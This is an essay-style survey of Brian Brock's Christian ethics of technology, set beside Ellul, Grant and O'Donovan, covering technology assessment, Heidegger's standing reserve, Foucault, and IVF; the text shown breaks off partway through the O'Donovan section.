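# Brian Brock and the theological critics of technology: Ellul, Grant, O'Donovan, Borgmann and later writers on AI

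## Brock's argument: technology as a way of living and seeing

Brian Brock (born 1970) is a moral theologian from Texas who writes about technology, disability and the place of the Bible in ethics. He studied biomedical and clinical ethics at Loma Linda University, took a doctorate in Christian ethics at King's College London in 2003 and joined the University of Aberdeen in 2004, where he now holds a personal chair. His doctoral thesis grew into *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age* (2010). Its main claim is that technology is a way of living and seeing before it is a set of devices. He means the habit of approaching everything, including people, as material to order and manage by method, which the book's abstract calls technological rationality.

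Four earlier critics of technology made related arguments. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay Protestant theologian, argued in 1954 that the use of rational methods to pursue efficiency had spread from machines into every field of life. The Canadian philosopher George Grant (1918–1988) wrote in 1969 that technology was the fate of modern societies, something people live inside and can't simply put down. In 1984 the English theologian Oliver O'Donovan (born 1945) warned that new reproductive medicine was leading parents to think of children as things they make. The same year Albert Borgmann (1937–2023), a German-born philosopher in Montana, described how devices deliver warmth or music while hiding the work behind them. Brock devotes a chapter to Grant but none to the other three, so similarities between his work and theirs don't by themselves show that they influenced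 him.

In the first part of the book, "The Attempt to Claim Christ's Dominion," Brock works through Martin Heidegger, Grant and Michel Foucault to describe the technological outlook. In the second, "Seeking Christ's Concrete Claim," he looks for a Christian way of living inside it. In *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, a review article for the journal *Churchman*, Andrew Cameron (2012) explains that the second part answers Heidegger with Augustine, Grant with Karl Barth, and Foucault with the contemporary German theologian Bernd Wannenwetsch. Cameron also complains that Brock doesn't always use what he finds in his long chapters, so the argument is less tightly connected than the plan suggests.

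### Why technology assessment cannot judge technology

Brock begins and ends with technology assessment, the official practice of forecasting a technology's effects to weigh benefits against harms. The US Congress set up an office for it in 1972 and closed the office in 1995. Peter Leithart, in the Theopolis Institute's *Christian Ethics In Technological Age* (2018), calls the practice the closest thing to a widely accepted ethics of technology. It aims for companies to profit and the public to benefit.

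Brock objects to the standards used in technology assessment, rather than to the quality of its forecasts. To weigh benefits against harms, an assessor must already have decided what counts as a benefit. The assessor takes that standard from the surrounding culture, where Brock thinks people have already learned to see the world as material to be managed. The standard therefore comes from the same outlook as the technology it is used to judge. As Leithart reads him, assessment is itself a piece of technological thinking, with unexamined ideas about government, work and creation built in, so it can't provide an independent basis for judging the rest of that thinking.

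Brock also argues that people start evaluating a technology too late, only once they have made it, because most assume that tools are morally neutral until somebody uses them well or badly. He thinks evaluation should start before the tool exists, because artifacts already embody shared judgments about what is worth doing. The decision to build is therefore political from the start, whoever makes it.

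Cameron adds an example from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a study of failures in complex systems. At a French nuclear plant, 63 valves malfunctioned, about 35% of those that staff had tested before start-up. The journal *Nuclear Safety* reported that, as a remedy, the plant would test valves more often and someone would study a better way to clean the air that some of them ran on. This remedy may well have been right, but an evaluator who thinks in those terms never examines the organization that let so many valves fail.

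Assessors who share a project's assumptions can still reject it. Auditors believe in profit as firmly as the companies they audit, and they still catch fraud. An assessment office can likewise advise against a reactor. But the argument holds up in a narrower form, because such an office can't easily ask whether a society should treat food or birth, for example, as a thing to optimize.

Taken that way, Brock's argument is a critique of technocracy, rule by technical experts and methods that treats questions about ends as questions about means. Brock himself tends to speak of management. His introduction has a section on "the Manager," and in an interview, *Technology, Precursors, Resistance* (2014), he says that "our world is a managed world," so full of responsibility that trust becomes unnecessary. The phrase "technocratic spirit" comes from Wannenwetsch's endorsement of the book, which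 appears in Mere Orthodoxy's *Christian ethics in a technological age*. A critic of technocracy can blame the experts, but on Brock's account ordinary people managing their own lives are as deeply involved as anyone.

### What Brock takes from Heidegger and Foucault

Brock draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) to describe the outlook that assessors and engineers share. Heidegger saw technology as the modern way of being in the world. His key term is standing reserve, meaning the world seen as stock waiting for use. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Standing reserve*, he writes that everything "is ordered to stand by, to be immediately on hand," ready for further ordering. Seen this way, a forest is so many cubic meters of timber. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) extends the list to people, who become "human resources," and even to vacations,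 which workers take to recharge so that they can produce more when they return.

Heidegger adds that people no longer even encounter stock as an object. They have to take account of an object's own shape, but stock has whatever shape the next use requires.

Brock accepts Heidegger's diagnosis of technology but disagrees with him about creation. Brock holds that creation has its own goodness and order. People see it only with human eyes, but it still calls for a fitting response from them. He calls Heidegger an "earth-centered relativist," a phrase John Dyer quotes in *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age*, his review for the Gospel Coalition.

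*Christ-marked*, in First Things, sets out Brock's reason for borrowing from a man like Heidegger. Brock argues that the secular West never erased its Christian inheritance, so even its rebels still ask Christian questions. He finds echoes of the medieval scholastics in Heidegger's sense that there is more to creation than creatures can think, and of the Protestant Reformers in his idea that a revelation can transform a person. Heidegger asks how something outside me can come to me and make me like itself. Brock replaces "something" with Christ and says that this restores the question to its proper setting. The doctrine is convenient, since it lets a theologian keep whatever he likes in a secular writer and credit it to the church. But little depends on it, because the origin of Heidegger's idea of standing reserve doesn't affect whether the idea is right.

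Heidegger says little about daily routines such as timetables. Grant, the subject of Brock's next chapter, finds the same outlook in shared political ideas of freedom and progress. For daily detail, Brock turns to Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French historian of prisons and clinics. Foucault's best-known example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which a guard could see any prisoner at any time. Brock reads it as a parody of the belief that God sees everything. Foucault traced the same arrangement in schools, hospitals and armies, where examinations and drills replaced the watchtower. Its elements are familiar from any factory or office: enclosed space, bodies sorted by function, ranks and a clock. People in such places need only follow the routine, whether or not they hold a theory of human beings as resources. Brock takes from Foucault the observation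 that what people do with their bodies can conflict with what they think and say, and can reveal more.

He also borrows Foucault's term "problematization" for the way that practices and habits of thought make some part of life show up as a problem. Problems, as Dyer explains, seem to call for tools and methods. For example, Brock often returns to a machine for testing human eggs, and once childlessness counts as an illness, nobody has to argue that we should look for a cure.

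Brock combines the two borrowings in his discussion of work. When managers divide a job finely enough, each worker can enjoy the technical puzzle and lose sight of the product. Brock's example is napalm, which a chemist can make stickier without thinking about how it kills. Jana Bennett, in The Christian Century's *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age, by Brian Brock*, picks out a related example, the move from face-to-face combat to high-altitude bombing, which turns the enemy into a faceless mass. She says that, for Brock, the worst loss is the ability to see another person as a neighbor.

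### Two craftsmen and three theologians

Brock describes making differently, and his favorite illustration is a pair of craftsmen from the Bible. Bezalel, in Exodus 35, is the artisan whom God fills with his Spirit to work gold, silver, bronze, stone and wood for the tabernacle, Israel's tent of worship. Demetrius, in Acts 19, is a silversmith in Ephesus who makes shrines of the goddess Artemis. When Paul's preaching threatens sales, Demetrius gathers his fellow craftsmen, reminds them where their income comes from and adds that the honor of the goddess is at stake, and a riot follows.

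Someone carrying out a technology assessment of the two workshops would find that both men are skilled, work precious metal and have satisfied customers. The assessor might well prefer the workshop in Ephesus, which has the larger market. For Brock, such an assessment leaves out whom the work honors, on which everything else depends. "All building serves some lord," he writes, and he thinks that modern people, trained to look for choices between options, can no longer see that making and worship belong together. Demetrius did see this, and in his speech he speaks of the money and the goddess together.

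The example is easier than most because both men make religious objects, so their work is clearly worship. It is harder to see making a kettle that way. Brock goes further and says that the faith a piece of building expresses is the only ground for assessing it. That can't be right as it stands, because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge whatever its engineer worships. Cameron also points out that medical scanners, unlike idols, work. Brock needs the weaker claim that the wish behind a scanner, to control the world and often the neighbor, can be the same wish that once led people to worship Baal. That will be true of some machines and not others, so we have to look at each case.

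Brock uses Augustine's *City of God*, in which two cities differ by what they love, to explain what has gone wrong in a case like that of Demetrius. On this account, people misperceive the world because they love things in the wrong order. Brock says Augustine has no objection to more skill, so long as service, confession of sin and gratitude to God govern its use. Brock is therefore impatient with talk of limits, because someone who asks how far a technology may go still has the original desire and is asking only where to stop. Brock thinks that a person who reasons like this acknowledges God as a supplier and would otherwise prefer to be rid of him.

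Brock recognizes that Augustine's idea of order has a weakness of its own. It owes a good deal to Neoplatonism, the late Greek philosophy of a graded cosmos, and easily leads to the argument that making things is good because God makes things and humans are makers too. Demetrius could have made the same argument. Karl Barth (1886–1968), the Swiss Protestant theologian, blocks it by insisting that people learn what the order of creation is from Jesus Christ. In Christ's death and resurrection God reconciles humanity to himself, and Brock takes this reconciliation to be how the world holds together. On this view, nobody can learn the right use of things by inspecting nature or human talent. People instead come to see the particular neighbor whom schemes and plans had hidden. This is also a reply to Grant's picture of modern freedom as the steady removal of limits on the will, because for Barth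 the knowledge of Christ gives human life a direction. However, an unbeliever has no independent way to check any of this, which is a problem for a public body that must decide about a new machine, since its members will include unbelievers.

For Brock, reconciliation takes place in the congregation. From Wannenwetsch he takes the idea that worship is itself political life, in which people learn to live together under one lord. They practice being reconciled, speaking honestly and judging matters in common. A congregation can learn to trust one another's word in this way, whereas the drill Foucault describes teaches people rank. Leithart considers the chapter on this one of the book's best, and describes worship there as a challenge to the reduction of everything to economics and to the use of fear as an institution. Brock doesn't claim that churches manage this reliably. He writes that their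 members still live by the world's patterns in many areas, and he starts from whatever reconciling is already going on among them.

### Listening in place of principles

Brock offers no rule for making decisions about technology. He would rather not speak of "principles" at all, because the word encourages people to think that ethics consists of applying them. His reasoning follows from the first half of the book. If the trouble with technology lies in an addiction to method, then a method for making Christian decisions about technology brings that addiction into the church. In *What is a Christian's responsibility in a technological age?*, Jason Thacker explains that ethics for Brock is a faith so formed that the believer sees creation as it really is, rather than a set of moral claims that theologians derive from the creeds.

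In the 2014 interview Brock uses Noah and Babel to explain the difference. Noah built the ark because he heard that he had to do it if he wanted to go on living with God, not because the moral rules of his day demanded it or because shipbuilding had reached its next stage. The builders of Babel, by contrast, had invented an unusually hard brick and got the idea for the tower from it.

Brock has a second argument, which doesn't depend on Noah. People work out moral methods on the cases they know, and a new technology may present a case the world has never seen. He calls this a problem for the whole of modern ethical theory. That seems too strong, because old rules often fit new machines well. The rule against murder, for example, applies to drones without revision. Old rules tend to miss changes that nobody experiences as a decision, such as when people began keeping a telephone in the bedroom.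 Brock is persuasive about these changes, and he says himself that the gospel throws doubt on activities people never saw as the result of a choice.

Listening, as Brock describes it, is less mystical than the word suggests. The believer reads Scripture with the actual situation in view and looks hard at the people the decision affects. The believer also prays with a willingness to have his or her desires changed, not as a way to get results. Action follows, but Brock treats it as provisional and calls obedience "a set of experiments in service." His model, taken from Luther, is marriage. A spouse is a particular person whose unplanned needs require a change of behavior, and Brock thinks every neighbor has a claim to some of that attention. According to Leithart, Brock puts listening ahead of good habits partly because a person with only habits to go on has no way to criticize them, while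 God's word comes from outside.

An obvious worry is how anyone can tell God's voice from a strong preference. Brock's safeguards are the congregation and the Bible, whose fixed list of books gives Christians a common place to meet and argue. In the interview he even allows that this fixed canon is a "technique" in a good sense, because it keeps people talking with one another across the generations. If one technique can serve listening, others might too, including a modest checklist for a hospital ethics committee. Brock's remarks on institutions also suggest room for procedure. He notes that the Good Samaritan left the wounded man at an inn, and that some inns are better places to leave someone than others, so attention to a single neighbor requires realistic thinking about institutions. His refusal of method then looks more like a view that hearing should come before procedure.

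### Objections

Dyer's complaint is one that many readers will share. It is hard to come away from the book with concrete actions, or with a way of approaching the next technology. He then half withdraws it, and wonders whether he feels this only because the technological ideal has taught him to treat books as tools. Brock could use that reply, but he would be wise not to lean on it, since a theory that counts every complaint as a symptom can never lose an argument. (Cameron makes the same move when he says that defensive reviews confirm Brock's thesis.)

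A better reply points to the cases in Brock's later chapters, which deal with eating, sex and work. He wants people to learn where their food comes from and to make local, tactical judgments about what is on offer. In the interview he attacks the "idiot proof" assembly line and suggests some arrangements that look financially inefficient may be ways of loving a neighbor. He would like Christians in finance to reject the bonus culture, and he speaks well of the Occupy movement. These examples are concrete but thin, and a hospital board could not use them to decide whether to buy a given machine.

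Bennett also asks why old practices such as prayer should escape technology's influence if technology has shaped everyone from within. Brock can only answer that prayer doesn't rely on the person praying, because God speaks from beyond the present age. That is a real answer for a believer, but it doesn't explain why so many praying churches are, as Bennett observes, eager for the latest gadget.

Cameron admires the book but raises a different objection in the *Churchman* article, that Brock regularly asks readers to accept impressions that are hard to prove. For example, Brock quotes Grant's claim that Western societies hold a "monolithic" belief in technological efficiency as the main purpose of the community, and that they have come to pursue progress for its own sake. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, and the same societies also spend a great deal on things with other purposes,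 such as pensions and football.

Brock can say that he is describing a way of seeing, and that the test of such a description is whether readers recognize their own lives in it. But recognition is weak evidence, as an example in Cameron's article shows. To illustrate the disciplined factory, Cameron quotes at length from Mike Daisey's radio monologue about the Chinese plants that assemble Apple products. A great many people found it convincing, but in March 2012 *This American Life*, which had broadcast it, retracted the episode because Daisey had made parts of it up. (Cameron also cites a *New York Times* investigation into iPad factories where two explosions of aluminum dust had killed four workers, and that doesn't depend on Daisey.) A smaller claim would serve Brock nearly as well. He needs only to show that this outlook prevails where people decide what to build, and he could look for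 evidence of that in the minutes and assessment reports.

Brock's critique does not lead him to reject technology. Leithart reports that Brock finds it ludicrous to call for a freeze or rollback of technological development, and that he judges a technology by whether it can be an act of love for actual neighbors. Brock says the theological task is "to desacralize" technological rationality, which falls well short of renouncing it. According to AI and Faith's *Interview with Brian Brock*, he has no ethical objection to AI so long as its makers pursue the right goals.

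He also has a personal stake. The book's cover photograph shows his son Adam on the fourth day of his life, blindfolded in an incubator and full of tubes. Adam nearly died that week, and medical technology saved him. Brock calls the incubator a second womb. Adam has Down syndrome, and Brock points out that people turn the same skills against children like him, through prenatal tests that parents use to avoid having them.

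In *Book uncovers hidden moral complexities*, Adam Sheridan (2022) writes that he recognized the blue light on the cover of Brock's book because his infant son had needed it for jaundice. He expected an account of how technology sustains life and didn't find one. His complaint is fair, since the section with "The Promise of Technology" in its title runs to about nine pages, and Brock spends more than half of them on human making in the Bible, from Noah to the prophets.

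## Ellul and Grant: technology as a system and as a fate

Brock thinks technology is a way of seeing, which implies that people can in principle learn to see differently. Jacques Ellul and George Grant were less hopeful. Ellul thought that modern methods had joined into a system that keeps growing whatever anyone intends. Grant thought that modern people had lost the ideas they would need to judge technology from outside it. Brock draws on Grant at length and has more in common with Ellul than his few references to him suggest.

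### Ellul and the one best way

Ellul published *La Technique* in 1954, and it appeared in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. Its subject is technique, which covers more than the machines the English title suggests. In The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Samuel Matlack gives Ellul's definition of technique as all the methods, in any activity, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency." Production lines and standardized school tests are both examples. In each case somebody has taken work that people did by habit or judgment, made the steps explicit and calculated which ones give the best result.

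Such methods are old, so Ellul had to explain why they took over only in the nineteenth century. Frank Elwell sets out Ellul's answer in *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of *Technique and Control* (2026). Guilds had forbidden their members to use some new methods, and the church had judged inventions by religious standards. Then landowners enclosed the common fields and drove peasants into the cities, where the old groups could no longer protect or restrain them. Ellul thinks this loosening of social ties mattered more than the progress of science.

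From then on, he argues, the choice between methods became automatic. Once people have measured the methods and found one clearly more efficient, they have nothing left to discuss. His example, in an excerpt that No Tech Magazine published as *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010), is a surgical operation that has just become possible. He writes that it "is not an object of choice. It simply is." A surgeon who kept to the older, worse treatment would seem negligent.

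Technology also grows without an overall plan, a process Ellul calls self-augmentation. Cars need roads and traffic control, and their exhaust creates a demand for filters and emissions tests. Every solution brings in more technicians, who find more to improve.

He also claims that technique escapes moral control and "tolerates no judgment from without." He says industry and the armed forces adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. Marques-Rollison (2024), in *Technological Morality vs. The Ethics of Freedom*, draws on Ellul's ethical writings to add that a technical society develops its own morality, in which children want to be normal more than good and success proves that an action was right. Anyone who objects to an efficient method on moral grounds therefore faces a public whose morals already favor it.

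The surgical example makes the theory look stronger than it is, because nearly everyone wants the patient to live. Most comparisons are harder, since a method can save one group money while taking up another group's time. Bob on Books' *Questioning Technology with Jacques Ellul*, a review of a 2025 essay collection, mentions Jennifer Karns Alexander's argument that AI looks efficient partly because other sectors of society bear its inefficiencies. Somebody has to choose which losses count, even if people rarely notice making that choice. Brock's objection to technology assessment, that the assessor has already settled what counts as a benefit, therefore applies to Ellul's automatic selection too.

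### The missing half of *The Technological Society*

Ellul meant this argument to be read alongside his theology and ethics. In a letter that Marques-Rollison quotes, he explains that the original manuscript ran to more than a thousand pages and paired each chapter of sociology with a chapter of theology or ethics. No publisher wanted the whole manuscript, but Colin finally took the sociological chapters. The others went into the three volumes of *The Ethics of Freedom*.

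Ellul said that his theological books answer his sociological ones, though he didn't mean that they refute them. The sociological books describe a system that takes in every human activity. He reasoned that only something outside such a system could oppose it, and for him that was the God who reveals himself in Christ. He therefore held that freedom begins with faith and that no program of reform can produce it. He also distinguished hope from optimism, the expectation that things will turn out well, and recommended "pessimism in hope," which means acting faithfully without that expectation.

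Ellul's own life gives the clearest example. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he moved to a farm near the line between occupied France and the free zone. There he grew potatoes and helped people cross the line with forged papers, although this was not a plan for defeating the Nazis.

Ellul offered less guidance on technology. In later essays he called for an "ethics of nonpower," in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. David Gill, writing in Comment (2012), suggests skipping a computer upgrade or ignoring a student's test scores, and admits that these steps are meager. He thinks they still matter because, on Ellul's account, people now treat technology as sacred and grow indignant when anyone criticizes it. A small refusal shows that technology is an ordinary thing people may turn down.

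### Grant on willing and receiving

Grant argues that the Western idea of the good has changed. In the older account, as he describes it, goodness has a claim on people before they decide what they want, and they find what they are fitted for by obeying it. In the modern account, people create what they value, and the result is popularly called "quality of life." Grant links this change to technology because, if nothing in the world has a claim on us, we can treat all of it as raw material, and people who see only raw material will not look for such a claim.

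He doesn't call this nihilism, because he sees that majorities sincerely approve of many things, such as sexual freedom and scientific discovery. He also warns comfortable Westerners against sneering at the hope of ending hunger and disease.

Grant thinks liberalism can't restrain the change because it rests on the same idea of freedom. *Technology and Empire* (1969) describes a North America where people differ freely over food, sex and worship, but do so in restaurants, motels and churches that look alike from coast to coast. The society's public purpose is not open to argument. In a passage that Brock uses, Grant says liberal criticism has removed the general idea of human excellence from the popular mind but set no barrier against the particular idea of excellence that guides the most powerful people.

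Liberals accept that one person's freedom stops at another's rights, but Grant argues that they understand such limits as a contract, which holds only while the parties want what it gives them. That is unfair to many liberals, who think torture is wrong whatever anyone has agreed. His better point is that they find it hard to explain why torture is wrong if people create all values.

### The sentence about the computer

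In *Thinking About Technology*, an essay from *Technology and Justice* (1986) that the journal *Communio* reprinted in 2001, Grant analyzes a computer scientist's statement that "The computer does not impose on us the ways it should be used" and argues that it is false. He acknowledges that it sounds like common sense. A computer can help a hospital or a secret police force, so the fault in any misuse seems to lie with the user.

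Grant starts with the words "does not impose." Computers, he says, exist only because a civilization adopted a particular idea of knowledge, in which the knower summons things and makes them give their reasons. Schools train everyone in this idea, and nobody can qualify for much without it. He calls this idea a destiny, meaning the assumptions that most people inherit and take for granted. Because this destiny imposes itself, he argues, the computer does too. That is the weakest step in the argument, because a product need not have the same power over people as whatever produced it. Paper clips, for example, come out of the same industrial civilization, and nobody feels ruled by them.

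The argument about the word "ways" is much stronger. Grant's example is the card on which a school records each child's skills and behavior. To store the information on a computer, someone must first sort it into classes, and from then on the records can distinguish the children only in the terms those classes allow. Better software may allow more classes, but users still have to classify. Grant makes a parallel argument about cars. Canadians wanted an efficient car for long distances, and by adopting it they tied their economy and habits more closely to those of the United States. He remarks that seventy-five years earlier nobody would have disputed the claim that the automobile doesn't impose the ways it should be used.

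He adds that only societies with large corporations can build computers, so these machines rule out some kinds of community, whoever owns them. This claim has held up well, unlike a forecast he repeats that IBM might outgrow every national economy within thirty years.

Grant argues that modern politics offers no independent standard for choosing among the uses that remain, because capitalist liberalism, communism and national socialism all came from the same account of reason as the computer. He says that a proof would require a detailed history of the modern West, and he doesn't attempt one. His argument depends heavily on this common origin, which is also its least supported premise. Supporters of the three systems disagreed violently about what machines were for, and a common origin, even if they had one, didn't settle the question for them.

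Grant ends with the word "should," which once expressed a debt. He quotes Chaucer, who uses "shal" for the faith that a speaker owes to God and to another person. Grant asks to whom we owe the proper use of a computer. He thinks modern people can answer only conditionally, that we should use it in a certain way if we want a certain kind of society. The computer scientist relies on the older meaning of "should" to reassure his listeners, while praising a freedom that has removed that meaning.

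Grant concludes that people imagine they are picking tools from supermarket shelves when they have bought a "package deal" that includes their ideas about what tools and purposes are. He points to the public argument over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The people who were worried could speak only of specific dangers, and the argument ended once scientists had shown how to meet them. This is a good example, but it doesn't show that people can object publicly only by citing dangers. When Germany passed a law in 1990 forbidding research on human embryos, the law's supporters appealed to human dignity as well as safety.

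### Grant's engagement with Ellul

Grant knew Ellul's work well. He reviewed *The Technological Society* for the magazine *Canadian Dimension* in 1966, and ten years later he supervised Katharine Temple's doctoral thesis, *The Task of Jacques Ellul* (1976), at McMaster University in Ontario. Temple, who had interviewed Ellul in France in June 1974, attributes the controversy over him largely to people who had read only half of his work. One part of her thesis covers his sociology and the other his reading of the Bible. Her conclusion includes a section headed "Technique is Not the Enemy."

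In the 1986 essay, Grant objects to the European term "technique", which Ellul used, though he doesn't name Ellul. He thinks it makes modern methods sound like the old crafts with better results. He prefers "technology" because it joins the Greek words for making and for systematic study, two activities he thinks modern science has merged. Grant argues that modern physics had aimed at mastering nature from the start, so Einstein was not putting a neutral science to an unrelated use when he advised Roosevelt that physicists could build an atomic bomb.

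This reflects a disagreement about causes. Ellul, who learned his sociology from Marx, thought histories of ideas explained little and looked to population, law and the breakup of villages. Grant looked for a change in how people thought. He suggested, very tentatively, that Europeans came to understand all of reality as will when they tried to combine Greek philosophy with the exclusive claims of the Bible. The disagreement matters for Brock because, if Ellul is right, the system could carry on even if people changed how they thought.

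### What Brock adopts and what he changes

Brock sides with Grant about causes. The headings of his 36-page chapter on Grant, as listed in the table of contents, move from the "axioms" of a technological age to their consequences and then to protest. According to Cameron in *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, Brock adopts Grant's view that people used to see themselves as taking part in a natural order and now see themselves as makers of history. They measure the good by what they intend, and they understand freedom as the removal of whatever still restrains the will. Leithart, writing for the Theopolis Institute, notes that Brock also follows Grant in treating abortion as a natural expression of this outlook, a rebellion against the "tyranny" of the body.

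Brock also complains in this chapter that people evaluate technologies only after making them. Grant makes the same complaint about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

Grant and Brock disagree about the remedy. Grant thinks that a firm "no" to a line of research requires knowing, before anyone calculates the results, that some actions are unjust. Brock distrusts principles settled in advance and relies on Barth instead. In the line Cameron quotes, Barth says that knowing Christ gives human life a direction because life also "acquires a destiny." Grant sees a technological destiny that people can barely think about, but Brock says that God has given them a different destiny.

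Grant might not have welcomed the correction. In the 1986 essay he complains that the "poor remnants of theology," which he says one may call German theology, also rank what is possible above what exists. He names nobody, but he could have seen a theology like Barth's, which centers on God's free action, as another version of the modern admiration for will. Brock would answer that God's freedom is the freedom to love particular creatures, so it gives people no license to remake them.

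This is an argument between two Christians, though Dyer writes that none of Brock's three philosophers would have claimed to be Christian. He is fair about Heidegger and Foucault but wrong about Grant, who dated his belief in God to an experience in wartime England and later joined the Anglican church. The chapter *Faith and Justice in the Technological Era* (2001) appears in a book on Grant subtitled *The Christian Foundations of His Thought*.

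Brock's stated debt to Ellul is slight. Ellul's name appears in none of the 2010 book's headings, and when asked about his influences in the interview *Technology, Precursors, Resistance*, Brock names the theologians Stanley Hauerwas, Colin Gunton, Michael Banner and Hans Ulrich. He praises Ellul once in that interview, for a book on the Bible rather than for his sociology. Brock calls the book *The Origin of the City*, presumably meaning *The Meaning of the City*. He takes from it the idea that modern technology repeats what Adam and Eve did when they sewed fig leaves together, covering their guilt by providing for themselves without God. Brock adds that God then gave them something technically better, coats of animal skin. Yet Cameron was surprised to find no fig leaves in the 2010 book's survey of human making in the Bible, where the idea would have fitted best.

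The larger similarities between Ellul and Brock probably come from Barth, since both men learned from him and Ellul told Temple how deeply he admired Barth's positions. Both want to "desacralize" technology, and both distrust moral codes that let people feel justified. Ellul describes ethics as a path that people make as they walk it, which is close to Brock's experiments in service. Mere Orthodoxy lists Brock's book as a successor to Ellul, Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman. That is a sensible grouping of critics of technology, but it isn't evidence that Brock learned from the other three.

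### A system with momentum or a habit people can unlearn

Critics have often accused Ellul of determinism. The historian Christopher Lasch did so in 1970, and a sociologist who reviewed *The Technological Society* complained that nobody could refute it because its thesis was largely true by definition. Ellul denied the charge, saying he was describing a probable development that would follow if people failed to pull themselves together. In a later essay for *The New Atlantis*, Matlack compares technique to a game in which Ellul sets out the rules and individuals may or may not play by them.

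Temple offered another defense in 1980, arguing that Ellul pushes present trends to their extreme so that people can see what they are asking for. Matlack found support for this view in his first essay but rejects it in the later one, because Ellul was "neither a polemicist nor a poet."

None of these replies quite works. In the foreword to *The Technological Society*, Ellul writes that the acts and ideas of individuals do not "here and now exert any influence" on social mechanisms. If so, it is hard to see how individuals could pull themselves together. His theology explains why he kept hoping, but it doesn't make the sociological claim more accurate. Grant hoped that Toronto would win popular victories over expressways, and protesters there did get the Spadina Expressway canceled in 1971. Ellul campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. He could more easily have defended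 the claim that people acting alone seldom change such things. Matthew Littlehale comes closer to that view in the 2025 collection, where he argues that local communities have to do the resisting.

Brock locates the problem in "the unconscious desires that sustain technological determinism." For him, the system has power over people because they want what it offers, and it can lose that power when God changes what they want. Cameron tells a story that supports this view. The writer Howard Rheingold visited Amish communities and found telephones in shanties in the meadows, each shared by several families. The Amish had judged the telephone by their own standard and changed how they used it. They knew that a phone in the house would be more convenient, but they didn't want to become people who interrupt a conversation to answer it.

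Matlack's example of the American food supply in 2020 counts against Brock. The journalist Michael Pollan reported that a farmer who sold millions of eggs in liquid form, for dishes such as school omelets, lost his buyers during the lockdown. He had no equipment to grade eggs for shops, no cartons and no contracts, so he killed thousands of hens while supermarkets ran short of eggs. Seeing every hen as a gift from God would not have given him a way to sell the eggs. Pollan also found small farmers who had avoided these problems. Brock's advice to learn where food comes from might lead more people to buy from farms like theirs. With enough customers, such farms could change the supply chain, but too slowly to have saved the hens killed during the lockdown.

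## O'Donovan and Borgmann: created order and daily practices

Ellul and Grant described technology on the scale of whole societies, while O'Donovan started with having a child and Borgmann with keeping a house warm. O'Donovan thought people could know the order God gave to creation and rely on it, and Borgmann thought they could rely on keeping up certain demanding practices. Brock is wary of relying on either.

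### Begetting and making

O'Donovan gave the five lectures in *Begotten or Made?* in London in 1983, five years after the birth of the first IVF baby. Many of his listeners were doctors. In the introduction, which Mars Hill Audio quotes, he says they were depressed more by a sense that they no longer had any decisions to make than by the number of hard decisions.

O'Donovan's title comes from the Nicene Creed, in which Christians say that the Son of God is "begotten, not made." The bishops at Nicaea meant that the Son shares the Father's nature and isn't something the Father decided to produce. O'Donovan applies the contrast to human beings. Parents beget a child who is the same kind of being as they are and can therefore become their companion and equal. A maker produces something unlike himself, which exists because of his project and remains at his disposal, as a bowl does for a potter,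 who may smash it if he dislikes it.

O'Donovan thinks modern people understand nearly everything they do as making. In a passage that Mere Orthodoxy reprints, he credits Grant's *Technology and Empire* and Ellul's *The Technological Society* with the insight that what marks a technological culture "is not anything that it does, but what it thinks." He points out that people talk of politics as "making a better world" and of love as "building a successful relationship." On this view, every situation is raw material for making something.

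The phrases are weak evidence, since English speakers talked of "making peace" and "making friends" long before modern technology. The credit is also more accurate for Grant than for Ellul, who put less weight on ideas. But it helps explain why O'Donovan and Brock sound so alike on this subject. Both had read Grant, so the similarity doesn't show that Brock got the idea from O'Donovan.

### The resurrection and the order of creation

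*Resurrection and Moral Order* (1986) gives the theology behind O'Donovan's view of medicine. Its thesis is that God vindicated the created order by raising Jesus from the dead, confirming that the world he had made was good and that he would not abandon it to sin and death. To act well is to act in keeping with that order, which people discover rather than invent.

In an extract on Mere Orthodoxy, O'Donovan says that anyone who thinks about morality must decide early on whether the forms of order that people seem to see in the world are real: "Either they are there, or they are not." His examples are that vegetables serve animals as food and that human beings are one another's equals in kind. The second example is important to *Begotten or Made?*, because if nobody made human equality, a laboratory cannot grant it or take it away.

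O'Donovan doesn't claim that people see the created order clearly. First Things' *Law and Gospel in Public* describes how the philosopher Jamie Smith draws on O'Donovan to argue that the order is objective but that fallen people perceive it badly. According to Tranter (2018), in *Without Elimination*, O'Donovan thinks Protestant ethics has often confused what exists with what people can know.

Tranter himself complains that the book looks backward too much. The resurrection restores the old creation and also begins a new one, and Tranter finds that O'Donovan lets the restoration control what he can say about the new creation. The theologian Stanley Hauerwas made a blunter version of this complaint, which Doerksen summarizes in *O’Donovan, Ethics as Theology* as too much order and not enough resurrection.

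### IVF and the egg-testing machine

O'Donovan has several objections to IVF. The first is that medicine exists to cure the sick, and "childlessness itself is not a pathological condition." A couple can go for years without conceiving although neither is ill, and he doubts that IVF doctors are alert to the difference. He also values the role of chance in conception. He argues that parents who leave something to chance admit that, even if they could direct the outcome, they could not direct it well. IVF removes much of that chance, and clinics that implant several embryos to improve the odds are applying a factory's standard of efficiency. His most serious concern is that IVF separates having children from sex. He fears that the child then becomes a project the couple has chosen, and that sex becomes a kind of play.

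He also rejects the use of donated sperm or eggs, and denies that adoption is a precedent for it. Adoptive parents take in a child who already exists, whereas a couple who use a donor bring a third person into the act of procreation.

O'Donovan is harsher about embryo research. According to The Gospel Coalition's review, he thinks that people who don't know when personal existence begins should protect the embryo from conception onward. Researchers have instead produced human beings whose status is doubtful and experimented on them. He concludes that "when we start making human beings we necessarily stop loving them." This is persuasive about an embryo created for an experiment and then discarded, but plainly untrue of most IVF children, whose parents have often gone through years of treatment because they wanted a child to love.

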